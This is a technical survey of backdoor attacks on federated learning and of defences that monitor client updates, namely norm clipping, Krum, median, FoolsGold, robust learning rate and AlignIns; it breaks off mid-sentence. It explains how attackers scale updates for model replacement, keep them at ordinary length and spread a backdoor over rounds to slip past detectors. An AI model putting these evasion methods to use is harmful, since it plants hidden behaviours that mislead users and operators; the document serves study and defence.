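# Detecting Backdoors in Federated Learning by Monitoring Gradients and Model Updates

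## Federated training, backdoors and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Each holder, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into a shared model. Google researchers introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). They proposed it for phones, whose owners type messages and take photos that are good training material but too private to upload. By 2019, Google was using it in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in the voice classifier for "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). Other groups had proposed it for hospital records, drug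 discovery and insurance risk.

Federated learning keeps clients' data private, so the server cannot check it. A malicious client can train its copy of the model to misbehave in one chosen circumstance, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor, and send the resulting update to the server alongside those from honest clients. The server still receives the updates each round, and many researchers have studied whether their numerical properties reveal which ones are malicious.

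### One round of training

Avent and colleagues divide a round into five steps. The server first picks some of the available clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on wi-fi. The server then sends them the model's current weights. Each client trains on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In SGD, the client takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the error grows fastest) and moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction. The server collects and combines what the clients return. Finally, it applies the combined result to the shared model, which the next round starts from.

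The basic rule for combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced along with the method. Let $w_t$ be the shared weights at the start of round $t$, $S$ the set of clients taking part, and $w_i$ the weights that client $i$ has after training. The client's update is the difference

$$\Delta_i = w_i - w_t,$$

and the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S} p_i \Delta_i,$$

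where the $p_i$ add up to one. In the original version $p_i$ is the client's share of the training examples. Some of the work on backdoors gives every client the same weight instead. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks and defences, follow this practice because a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence. With ten equally weighted clients, each update moves the shared model by a tenth of its own length, which gives an attacker a reason to scale its update up.

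### From gradients to updates

If each client takes a single step with learning rate $\eta$, the update is just the gradient times a negative constant:

$$\Delta_i = -\eta\, g_i(w_t).$$

A server that knows $\eta$ can convert one into the other, and the angle between two clients' updates equals the angle between their gradients. McMahan and colleagues call this special case FederatedSGD. It costs a great deal of communication, so in practice clients take many steps before reporting. The update is then a sum along the path the client has travelled, as in the analysis of local training in *HO-FL* (2026):

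$$\Delta_i = -\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_i(w_{i,k}),$$

where $w_{i,k}$ stands for client $i$'s weights after $k$ of its $K$ steps. Only the first gradient in the sum belongs to the shared model. The client computes all the others at points its own data have led it to, so clients that begin a round with identical weights can move apart before it ends. This is client drift.

A toy case adapted from Sun and Tao (2026), *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, illustrates the difference. Take a model with a single weight $w$, currently 0, and two honest clients. One client's loss is $(w-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $w = 1$, and the other's is $(w+1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $w = -1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves each client's weight 0.1 towards its own minimum. Ten steps move it about 0.65, whereas ten copies of the first gradient would move it 1.0, because the gradient shrinks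 as the weight approaches the minimum. The two clients' updates are exact opposites and average to zero, so the shared weight stays at 0, which minimizes the average loss. More generally, Sun and Tao point out that client gradients can be large at a global optimum and still cancel. This complicates outlier detection, because honest updates may not shrink or become more alike as training finishes.

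Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, call the negative of the averaged update a "pseudo-gradient", since the server can feed it to an optimiser as though it were a gradient. The difference from a true gradient matters when a detector is based on reasoning that holds for true gradients. It matters more if clients train with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, because Adam rescales each coordinate by its gradient history and the update is then no longer a plain sum of gradients.

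"Gradient flow" here means the stream of gradients or updates from clients to server, both within a round and across rounds. The phrase has two better-known uses, neither of which is at issue in backdoor detection. In optimisation theory, it means the idealised process $\dot{w}(t) = -\nabla R(w(t))$, in which the weights $w$ move continuously down the gradient of the loss $R$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this process as the limit of gradient descent when the step size tends to zero. Engineers also use the phrase for the backward passage of gradients through a network's layers during training. Researchers in backdoor detection seldom use it, and write instead of update inspection, anomaly detection or poisoning detection. Titles in the bibliography of *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), a paper on backdoors in training without a server,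 include "deep model inspection", "local ultimate gradients inspection" and "direction alignment inspection".

### What a backdoor is

In an example from Avent and colleagues, an attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to associate the mark, called the trigger, with birds. It still recognises cars, but it classifies a green car as a bird when the picture has the mark. A trigger can also be something already in the scene, so nobody has to alter the image to activate the backdoor. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), an early and influential paper on the problem, described models that misclassify all purple cars, or all cars with a racing stripe, as birds.

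Other attackers want to ruin the model. Their attacks, called untargeted or availability attacks, are much easier to notice. They degrade the model so badly that they usually show up in standard performance metrics, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025).

A backdoor leaves those metrics almost untouched. If the test set contains no marked images, a test of ordinary accuracy never exercises the backdoor, and the score can be as good as a clean model's. A scene-based trigger does occur in ordinary data, but rarely: if one test image in a thousand shows a purple car, getting every one of them wrong costs a tenth of a percentage point. To measure the damage directly, the server would have to know the trigger, and the attacker is the one who chose it. (The boundary is not perfectly sharp. As Avent and colleagues point out, a backdoor keyed to a feature present in every test example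 is in effect an untargeted attack.)

### What each side controls

Most studies start from a similar threat model, a statement of what each party can do. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attacker full control of one or several clients. The attacker can choose those clients' training data, change their training procedure and settings, edit the resulting weights before sending them, and vary all of this from round to round. The attacker also knows the current model, because the server sends it to every participant, but cannot change the server's rule for combining updates. The other clients train honestly.

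In model poisoning, the attacker can alter the update itself, whereas in data poisoning the attacker only corrupts training examples and then lets training run normally. In a 2018 experiment on next-word prediction with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to make the backdoor work half the time with model poisoning, compared with 400 with data poisoning.

The server is trusted to follow the protocol and try to produce a clean model. Dao and colleagues assume that it can read every update in the clear, that one attacker controls 10% of the clients, and that those clients can share information with each other. They also make two less common assumptions. The first is that the attacker does not know how the server combines updates, which a study of adaptive attacks does not assume. The second is that the server has no clean data of its own. They argue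 that holding such data contradicts the privacy promise of federated learning, although several well-known detectors depend on a small proxy dataset. Assuming that the server can read each update is also a strong assumption, because secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol already in use when the first attacks appeared, shows the server only the sum of the updates.

### Institutions and devices

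How much a server can learn about a client also depends on how often that client takes part in training. Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks. Each has a known identity and may join every round, so the server can keep a record of its behaviour. One malicious client can have enormous influence and can attack continuously.

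In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other devices, drawn from a population of a million to ten billion. Each round involves perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. The server does not use device identifiers, and a given device will probably take part only once in training a model. A single malicious phone has little effect, but an attacker with many phones can appear as a new client each time, and a detector that relies on a client's history has almost no data to use.

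Because the server samples clients at random, the number of malicious updates varies from round to round. In the *BackFed* experiments on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, the server draws 10 of 100 clients each round, and 10 of the 100 are malicious. This gives an average of one malicious update per round, but the chance of drawing none is about 33%. A rule that always discards the most suspicious update would therefore discard an honest client's update in about a third of the rounds, however well it ranks them. For the same reason, the nominal share of attackers is a poor measure of exposure. In *SoK*, a systematic review of backdoor attacks that several clients mount together, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) argue that exposure depends on the sequence of malicious updates that reach the server.

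### Uneven data

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same source. Client data are almost never IID, because people photograph different things and write in different styles. As a result, a client's local loss can be what McMahan and colleagues call "an arbitrarily bad approximation" to the overall loss. Non-IID data are the main reason honest clients' updates differ.

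Researchers rarely have access to real client data, so they usually simulate uneven data across clients by dividing a public dataset. They commonly draw each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, then assign examples to match. The concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the split is, from a single class per client as $\alpha$ approaches zero to the same mixture for every client as $\alpha$ grows. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) tried eight values of $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated clients in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. In the most skewed settings, the accuracy of plain FedAvg was as low as 30.1%, compared with 86.0% for a centrally trained model.

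A value of 0.5 is now common. Dao and colleagues use it, and *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, describes it as severe imbalance. But the same value can mean different things in different papers. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ across the classes, so each of ten equal classes gets a tenth of it, while the formula in the fine-tuning paper gives every class the full $\alpha$. At 0.5, two pictures drawn at random from the same client show the same class about 70% of the time under Hsu's formula and 25% under the other, compared with 10% for perfectly even data. Dao and colleagues also found that earlier backdoor papers used values from 0.2 to 0.9. If two papers define $\alpha$ the same way, an excellent detection result at 0.9 comes from an easier test than a mediocre result at 0.2.

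### How studies keep score

Two of the usual measures describe the final model. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Lian and colleagues count only inputs whose true class differs from the attacker's target. Otherwise, if the target is "bird" and a tenth of the test pictures are birds, a model with no backdoor would score around 10%.

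The other three measures describe the detector's verdicts on individual updates:

- Recall is the share of malicious updates that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged updates that really are malicious.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest updates that the detector flags by mistake.

A defence can score well on one group of metrics and poorly on the other. A detector may catch most malicious updates and still leave a high ASR if the few it misses are enough to plant the backdoor. ASR may also stay low despite poor recall, because robust aggregation (a combining rule that limits the influence of outliers) can weaken the attack without identifying the malicious clients.

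Precision also depends heavily on how rare attackers are. In a round with 1,000 phones, 10 of them malicious, a detector with perfect recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag all 10 attackers and about 50 honest clients, so only about one flag in six would be correct. In a consortium of ten hospitals with one attacker, the same detector would flag at least one honest member in a little over a third of rounds, assuming its mistakes are independent. They probably are not independent under non-IID data, because the hospital with the most unusual patients is likely to be flagged repeatedly.

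## Why a backdoor should show in an update, and what its size reveals

In gradient descent, the length and direction of a client's update depend on the loss it minimizes and the data it trains on. Planting a backdoor changes both, which is why monitoring updates could reveal one. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (Mi, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argues that honest clients share an objective and have roughly similar data, so their gradients should resemble each other and a backdoored gradient should differ from them.

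Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The attacker trains towards a different objective.
2. Its update therefore differs from the one it would have sent as an honest client.
3. The difference is larger than the ordinary differences between honest clients.
4. The server sees each update separately.
5. Most updates are honest, or the server has clean data to compare them with.

### Which premises hold

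There is little doubt that the attacker has a different objective. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) describes it as a mixed one, because the malicious client has to fit the main task and the backdoor together. If a share $\rho$ of its examples carry the trigger and a false label, its loss is

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{main}} + \rho\,L_{\text{backdoor}},$$

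and its gradient is the same mixture of two gradients. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 20 images in each batch of 64 were backdoor images, so $\rho$ was about 0.31.

An attacker's update must differ from the one an honest client would have sent. Clients affect the shared model only through their updates, so if the two were identical, the model would be the same as without the attack. But this argument sets no minimum for the difference in any one round, and the server can't measure the difference directly because it never sees the honest update.

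The claim that the difference exceeds the variation among honest updates is much weaker, because it depends on clients having similar data. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failure of several defences to non-IID data, because honest updates then vary enough to hide a malicious one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that participants' updates were almost at right angles to each other, so they had hardly any direction in common.

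Some deployments use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server and so rules out nearly every detector. Limits on update length are a partial exception, because a client can prove cryptographically that its update is short enough without revealing it. In *Hammer and Anvil*, a theory of federated backdoors, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs efficient enough to use.

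Because the server samples clients at random, a round can lack an honest majority even when most clients are honest. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten, attackers make up at least half of the round about 14% of the time. Clean data would avoid this problem, but the server has to obtain them. Fenaux and colleagues give their server 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, slightly fewer than the average client holds. A sample that small may well lack the unusual data that make some honest clients look odd.

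### An update in two parts

A malicious update can be written as

$$\Delta = a + b,$$

where $a$ is the update the client would have sent after honest training and $b$ is whatever the backdoor adds. This is true by definition, but the server receives only the sum. *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (2024) goes further and divides the model's parameters into a main-task set and a backdoor set, on the grounds that the two tasks are largely independent. Even so, the paper notes that training on both tasks makes malicious updates statistically similar to honest ones. The division is not always clean either. When Wu and colleagues pruned neurons from a digit classifier, they eliminated a backdoor that turned 9s into 1s but not one that turned 9s into 5s. They explain that ordinary and backdoor behaviour sometimes use the same neurons.

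Suppose the model has only two weights, the main-task part of the malicious update is $a = (1, 0)$, and the backdoor part is $b = (0, 0.3)$. The full update is $(1, 0.3)$, with length $\sqrt{1.09} \approx 1.044$. The backdoor part is nearly a third as long as the main part but makes the update only 4.4% longer, because the lengths of perpendicular parts add as squares. It turns the update by $\arctan 0.3$, or 16.7 degrees. If $b$ is half as large, the extra length falls to 1.1%, while the angle is still 8.5 degrees. But if honest clients' updates point up to 30 degrees either side of $(1, 0)$, neither the length nor the angle looks unusual. The 30-degree assumption favors the server, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues found real updates to be nearly perpendicular to one another.

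The example is pessimistic in one respect, because a real update has millions of coordinates and honest clients may differ mostly in those that the backdoor barely changes. A server that examined the right coordinates might then detect $b$ clearly. Overall length and angle combine all the coordinates, which is why Mi and colleagues argue that a single coarse measure leaves the boundary between malicious and honest updates unclear.

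### Why the first attack enlarged its update

If this attacker joins a round with nine honest clients that all send $(1, 0)$, the server averages the ten updates and gets $(1, 0.03)$, which removes nine tenths of the backdoor part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw the same effect in their baseline, where malicious clients only poisoned their data. Averaging cancelled most of their contribution, and the rest soon faded from the shared model. The backdoor made progress only when the server selected malicious clients often.

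Their alternative, model replacement, works backwards from the model the attacker wants. Call its weights $w^*$. With $n$ equally weighted clients, the attacker needs an update $\tilde\Delta$ for which

$$w^* = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\tilde\Delta + \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_i\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde\Delta = n\,(w^* - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_i .$$

Near convergence the honest updates roughly cancel, so $\tilde\Delta \approx n\,(w^* - w_t)$. If the server takes a plain average of ten updates, the attacker has to enlarge its update by a factor of ten, and $(1, 0.3)$ becomes $(10, 3)$. The factor in the 2018 experiments was 100, because the server averaged 100 clients for word prediction, and for CIFAR-10 it drew ten clients but divided their summed updates by 100. One malicious client in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, after which it gradually declined.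 Wu and colleagues found that honest updates did not fully cancel in their experiments, so the factor of $n$ is an idealization.

An update ten or a hundred times the usual length is easy to notice. The length also depends on the backdoor. In the word-prediction experiments, making the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with the common word "amazing" took an update of length 37.3, compared with 89.5 for the rarer "palatable". Length is therefore a rough measure of how far the attacker is pushing the model away from what it would learn from ordinary data.

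### Clipping long updates

Norm clipping is the most direct response (the norm of an update is its length). The server picks a bound $M$ and replaces each update by

$$\frac{\Delta_i}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_i \rVert / M\right)} .$$

The server leaves updates shorter than $M$ unchanged and scales longer ones down to length $M$, keeping their direction. It could instead reject the longer updates. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) treats the two methods as equivalent, assuming that the attacker knows the bound and stays within it.

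Some defences, such as FLAME, which clips after filtering updates by direction, set $M$ to the median length in the round. In the example the median is 1, so $(10, 3)$ shrinks to $(0.958, 0.287)$ and averaging leaves a backdoor part of 0.029. Clipping removes what the attacker gained by enlarging its update, but leaves about the same backdoor part as an unenlarged attack, which would have contributed 0.03.

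Sun and colleagues tested fixed bounds on update length using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, one of them malicious. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, because it limited the attacker's update to a length of 0.1 before the thirtyfold enlargement. A bound of 5 was too loose on its own, though adding a little random noise to the updates helped.

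Clipping worked less well on text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues clipped word-prediction updates in rounds of 1,000 clients, and the attack still worked when 50 of the clients were malicious. Bounds tight enough to stop it also damaged performance on the main task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a bound of 10 cut backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 60–70% on Reddit comments. The right bound depends on how much the lengths of honest updates vary and on how many attackers are in the round, a number the server has to assume.

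### Krum and Multi-Krum

Clipping looks at each update on its own. Another family of rules, from research on distributed systems in which some machines may send anything at all ("Byzantine" machines), compares updates with each other. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, first proved that no fixed weighted sum is safe, because a single client can solve for the update that produces any result it likes. Model replacement uses the same algebra. Their rule, Krum, works in three steps:

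1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. Give each update a score, the sum of its $n - f - 2$ smallest distances, where $f$ is the number of attackers the server wants to withstand.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard all the others.

The score leaves out the largest distances because otherwise some attackers could send extreme updates that pull the overall centre away from the honest group, and another attacker could place its own update at the new centre.

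Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. It became more popular than Krum, although nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

Krum's original guarantee has demanding conditions. It requires $2f + 2 < n$ for $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, so ten clients can include at most three attackers. If the server draws ten clients from 100 of which ten are malicious, about 0.8% of rounds will include four or more attackers, and this is likely to happen at least once in a few hundred rounds. Honest gradients must also be IID and vary little relative to the true gradient. With ten clients and one attacker, the formula requires a typical honest deviation of less than about a fifth of the true gradient's length. Updates at nearly right angles to each other fall far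 short of this condition. The condition also gets harder to meet as training converges, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise from small batches may not.

Bareilles and colleagues drop the IID assumption and bound how far the combined update can be from the honest average. They measure this distance in units of honest spread, which is the root-mean-square distance of honest updates from their own average. For ten clients with one attacker, with Multi-Krum keeping nine updates, their bound is 1.62 units. No aggregation rule can guarantee a distance below 0.35 units in this case. These bounds limit only distance, and a displacement well within them can still contain a backdoor.

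Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that Krum makes backdoors easier to plant. Krum adopts one client's update whole, so a malicious update that is selected is not diluted and does not need to be enlarged. In their test with 1,000 participants, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them had a high probability of getting a malicious update selected.

Distances between updates become less informative in models with many parameters. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, cite a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the gap between the farthest and nearest points becomes negligible relative to the nearest distance as the number of dimensions grows. They recommend Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, because this gap grows faster than it does with Euclidean distance, by a factor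 of $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ parameters. However, for independent coordinates of similar size, Manhattan distances are also larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the relative gap shrinks at the same rate and any practical advantage must have another source. Huang and colleagues also note that checking length alone mainly catches updates that an attacker has enlarged.

### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each weight separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the clients' values for each weight. For the trimmed mean, it discards a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest, so $\beta$ has to be at least the share of attackers. Neither rule singles out a client, and the result can combine values from many of them.

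The analysis assumes that all clients draw their data from one distribution, that gradients have bounded variance and are not too skewed, and that attackers are a minority. Even then, the rules limit the attackers' influence but don't eliminate it. For strongly convex losses, Yin and colleagues show that no method can get the error below the order of $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of attackers and $k$ is the number of examples per client. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if the only assumption is a bound on the gradients' covariance, the error of both rules can exceed the best achievable by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For the 2.7-million-parameter image model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, this worst-case factor is about 1,600.

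Median-based aggregation also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. On the non-IID word-prediction task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured 16.2% main-task accuracy with the median, compared with 19.3% with averaging. The median mostly ignores the useful information that unusual clients contribute.

We can compare all these rules on the two-weight example. Suppose nine honest clients send updates of length 1 with second coordinates of −0.5, −0.35, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, so their directions lie within 30 degrees of the first axis. These second coordinates average to zero. The table gives the second coordinate of the combined update after one attacker joins.

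| Rule | Attacker sends (1, 0.3) | Attacker sends (10, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.030 | 0.300 |
| Clipping to the median length, then averaging | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping nine of ten | 0.089 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.038 | 0.063 |

Every rule greatly reduces the effect of the enlarged update. Against the small one, clipping makes almost no difference and the other three do worse than plain averaging. Multi-Krum does worst because the malicious update is in the middle of the group and so scores better than five of the nine honest ones. The rule keeps it and discards the honest update at −0.5, which would have pulled the average the other way. Different honest clients would give different numbers. Real models also behave less simply, and Dao and colleagues confirm that classical defences still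 suffice under some conditions.

### Why size weakens as a signal

An attacker can leave its updates at their natural length and spread the change over several rounds. In the example, ten rounds at 0.03 each would add up to the full 0.3 if honest clients did nothing to undo it. They usually undo some of it, so the attacker needs more than ten. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that data poisoning without enlargement needed 20% of the clients to match what model replacement achieved with 1%. A limit on size therefore forces the attacker to control more clients or take part in more rounds, which is useful protection where extra clients are hard to obtain.

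In *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning*, Bilgin (2021) tracked such unenlarged attacks round by round. Ten clients trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier, and the malicious ones labelled striped cars as birds. Bilgin recorded the largest change each client made to the biases in the network's final layer, where the backdoor showed most clearly. A single attacker with a third of its data poisoned stood out at first but became indistinguishable from the honest clients after about seven rounds. When two attackers shared the same amount of poisoned data, the difference disappeared after about five rounds. With five attackers, no difference was visible in any round. An attacker with one fiftieth of its data poisoned deviated much less in the early rounds, while one with only poisoned data stood out throughout.

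Although the lone attacker's backdoor barely worked, the attacker's deviation still disappeared, partly because its model and the shared model were converging on the main task.

Convergence also makes update size a weaker signal. Updates generally shorten as the loss falls, although clients with very different data may keep pushing the model in conflicting directions. A fixed bound therefore becomes looser over time. If honest updates shrink from length 2 to 0.5, a bound of 3 allows an attacker six times the normal length. A bound set at the median length adjusts automatically, but the backdoor part of the update may be shrinking too. Once the shared model gives the attacker's answer to triggered inputs, those examples produce almost no gradient. Bilgin concludes that a server has to catch the anomaly in the early stages of insertion. However, an attacker can start late, and Bagdasaryan and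 colleagues found that backdoors planted near convergence lasted much longer than those planted in the first rounds. Some later attacks are designed for durability, and *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes one whose updates are harder to detect by either length or direction.

Fenaux and colleagues turn this into a general argument. They define a backdoor's deviation $\delta$ as the distance between the expected average of the malicious updates and that of the honest ones. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.3 for the plain attack and about 9.5 for the enlarged one. The larger $\delta$ is, the better outlier detection and robust aggregation work. But any rule that accepts at least one update has some value of $\delta$ below which a backdoored update passes. The argument falls short of a full proof, since they do not show where that value lies or whether a backdoor that small would work. Their experiments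 suggest that a weak backdoor is easier to remove afterwards. They removed one planted by a single non-adaptive attacker among 20 clients by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 clean pictures.

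## Direction and signs of an update

An attacker that keeps its updates at an ordinary length still has to point them towards the backdoor. The usual measure of whether two updates $u$ and $v$ point the same way is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\langle u,v\rangle$ is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposites. Length has no effect on it. In the two-weight example, the plain malicious update (1, 0.3) and the enlarged one (10, 3) both have a similarity of 0.958 with the honest update (1, 0).

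### Outliers or look-alikes

Cosine similarity can identify outliers, the updates that have little similarity with the rest. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) instead proposes distrusting updates that are too similar to each other. The paper addresses an attacker who joins under several accounts, called sybils. The sybils share a goal, while each honest client has its own data, so the sybils' updates are more alike.

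Their opening experiment shows how treating outliers as malicious can fail. Each of ten honest clients held images of a single handwritten digit, and the sybils held 1s labelled as 7s. The model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one sybil and 96.2% with two, since only one honest client had any 1s. The sybils trained on the same task while the honest clients had almost nothing in common, so the sybils' updates lay closer together, and in this kind of setting Multi-Krum removed honest clients. Multi-Krum measures distance, but searching for outliers by angle has the same difficulty.

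FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues built on the look-alike reading, adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far. Two sybils may look different in any single round, because each trains on a random batch, but their totals $H_i$ should converge on the same direction. The server then finds each client's closest match and sets a provisional weight

$$a_i = 1-\max_{j\neq i}\cos(H_i,H_j).$$

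An honest client can resemble a sybil by chance, so before this step the server scales down a client's similarity to any client that has a closer match of its own. It then divides all the weights by the largest one, passes them through $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}+0.5$ and clips the result to between 0 and 1. After the division, a weight below 0.38 becomes 0 and a weight above 0.62 becomes 1. Two sybils with a similarity of 0.9 therefore lose all their influence, provided some other client resembles no other client.

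FoolsGold needs no estimate of the number of attackers, and it held up even when 990 sybils joined ten honest clients. With five sybils, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time whether the honest clients held one class each or an even mixture. (Most of these experiments compared updates within a round and left out the history.)

Looking for similar updates fails to catch a lone attacker, because no other attacker is sending updates like its own. Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold did worst in this case, and on a network-intrusion dataset it wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker. They recommend combining FoolsGold with a defence against small numbers of attackers.

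FoolsGold can also fail when honest clients have similar data. In *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) divided Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, evenly among clients and corrupted a tenth of the clients. The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images with FoolsGold, the same as with plain averaging. They attribute this to FoolsGold giving all the clients nearly the same weight. The result conflicts with the earlier one on evenly mixed data, but the attacks differed. Fung's sybils relabelled a whole class, whereas these attackers added a small pattern to half the images of one class, which probably left their updates more like honest ones.

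Results on another attack support the idea that FoolsGold works when attackers resemble each other. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) tested FoolsGold on evenly split CIFAR-10. BadNets, a data-poisoning attack with a fixed trigger, still had an ASR of about 69%, while Neurotoxin, which confines the backdoor to weights that changed little in the previous round, had an ASR under 3%. Xu and colleagues attribute the low ASR to this confinement, which they say makes the malicious updates more alike.

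### Reversing contested coordinates

Cosine similarity compresses millions of coordinates into one number. The robust learning rate (RLR), the defence that Ozdayi and colleagues proposed, looks at each coordinate separately and uses only its sign. For coordinate $j$, the server counts the clients that want to raise the weight, subtracts those that want to lower it, and compares the margin with a threshold $\theta$:

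$$\eta_j=\begin{cases}\eta_s & \text{if } \left|\sum_i \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{i,j})\right|\ge\theta,\\ -\eta_s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta_s$ is the server's learning rate, which multiplies the averaged update. With ten clients and a threshold of 4, a seven-to-three split in signs has a margin of 4, so the server applies the average as usual. A six-to-four split has a margin of only 2, so the server moves the weight in the opposite direction. The method assumes that honest clients' updates don't agree in sign on weights that only the backdoor needs, so the margin there is small and the server moves those weights against the attackers' direction.

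RLR doesn't single out any client. A long update gets no extra votes, but it still has a large effect on the average wherever the vote meets the threshold, unless the server clips it. The threshold depends on an assumed limit on the number of attackers. Suppose two of ten clients are attackers. With a threshold of 2, they could decide the direction of any coordinate on which the honest clients are evenly divided. With a threshold above 6, the server would reverse coordinates on which all eight honest clients agree if the attackers vote the other way.

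On the evenly split clothing pictures, RLR cut backdoor accuracy from 100% to 0 and main-task accuracy only from 93.4% to 92.9%. Main-task accuracy fell further, from 98.5% to 95.2%, on digits from 3,383 writers, whose data naturally differ. That drop roughly tripled the number of errors. When 40% of the clients were corrupt and the threshold was raised to match, accuracy on the clothing pictures fell from 92.7% to 82.5%. The vote on an update's sign is close for weights that matter to only a few honest clients, much as it is for weights that matter to the attackers, so RLR reverses the updates to both.

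This loss of accuracy is clearer on harder tasks. With no attacker present, Xu and colleagues measured 79.2% accuracy for RLR on evenly split CIFAR-10, compared with 89.5% for FedAvg. On an uneven split, RLR reached 59.9% and FedAvg 85.1%.

RLR also slows convergence, so Ozdayi and colleagues tried switching it on late, after the backdoor was in place. On the clothing images, backdoor accuracy fell from 100% at round 41 to 0% by round 124. On the digits, it fell from 99% to 2%, then climbed back to 45%. A higher threshold kept it at 1.4%, with main-task accuracy at 93.4%.

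A later comparison on Fashion-MNIST, in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), reversed the ranking of the two defences. Under BadNets, RLR left an ASR between 31% and 65%, depending on the poisoning level, while FoolsGold kept it at about 3%. Neither defence is reliably better across experimental settings, even on the same dataset.

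### How AlignIns works

In AlignIns, a detector by Xu and colleagues, the server scores every update in each round on its overall direction and on how well its signs match a vote on signs. The server discards updates with an unusual value on either score and clips the rest. The detector needs no clean data and no record of past behaviour.

The first score is the cosine similarity between the update and the current weights of the shared model:

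$$\omega_i=\frac{\langle \Delta_i,w_t\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert}.$$

This score compares the update with the model itself, so a positive score means that the update tends to enlarge the existing weights and a negative score means that it tends to shrink them. Xu and colleagues report that malicious clients tend to have similar scores that differ from the honest clients' scores. Unlike the update's length, the score does not diminish as training converges. But two updates can point in very different directions and still make the same angle with $w_t$, so a backdoor can leave the score unchanged.

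For the second score, the server first takes the majority sign of each coordinate,

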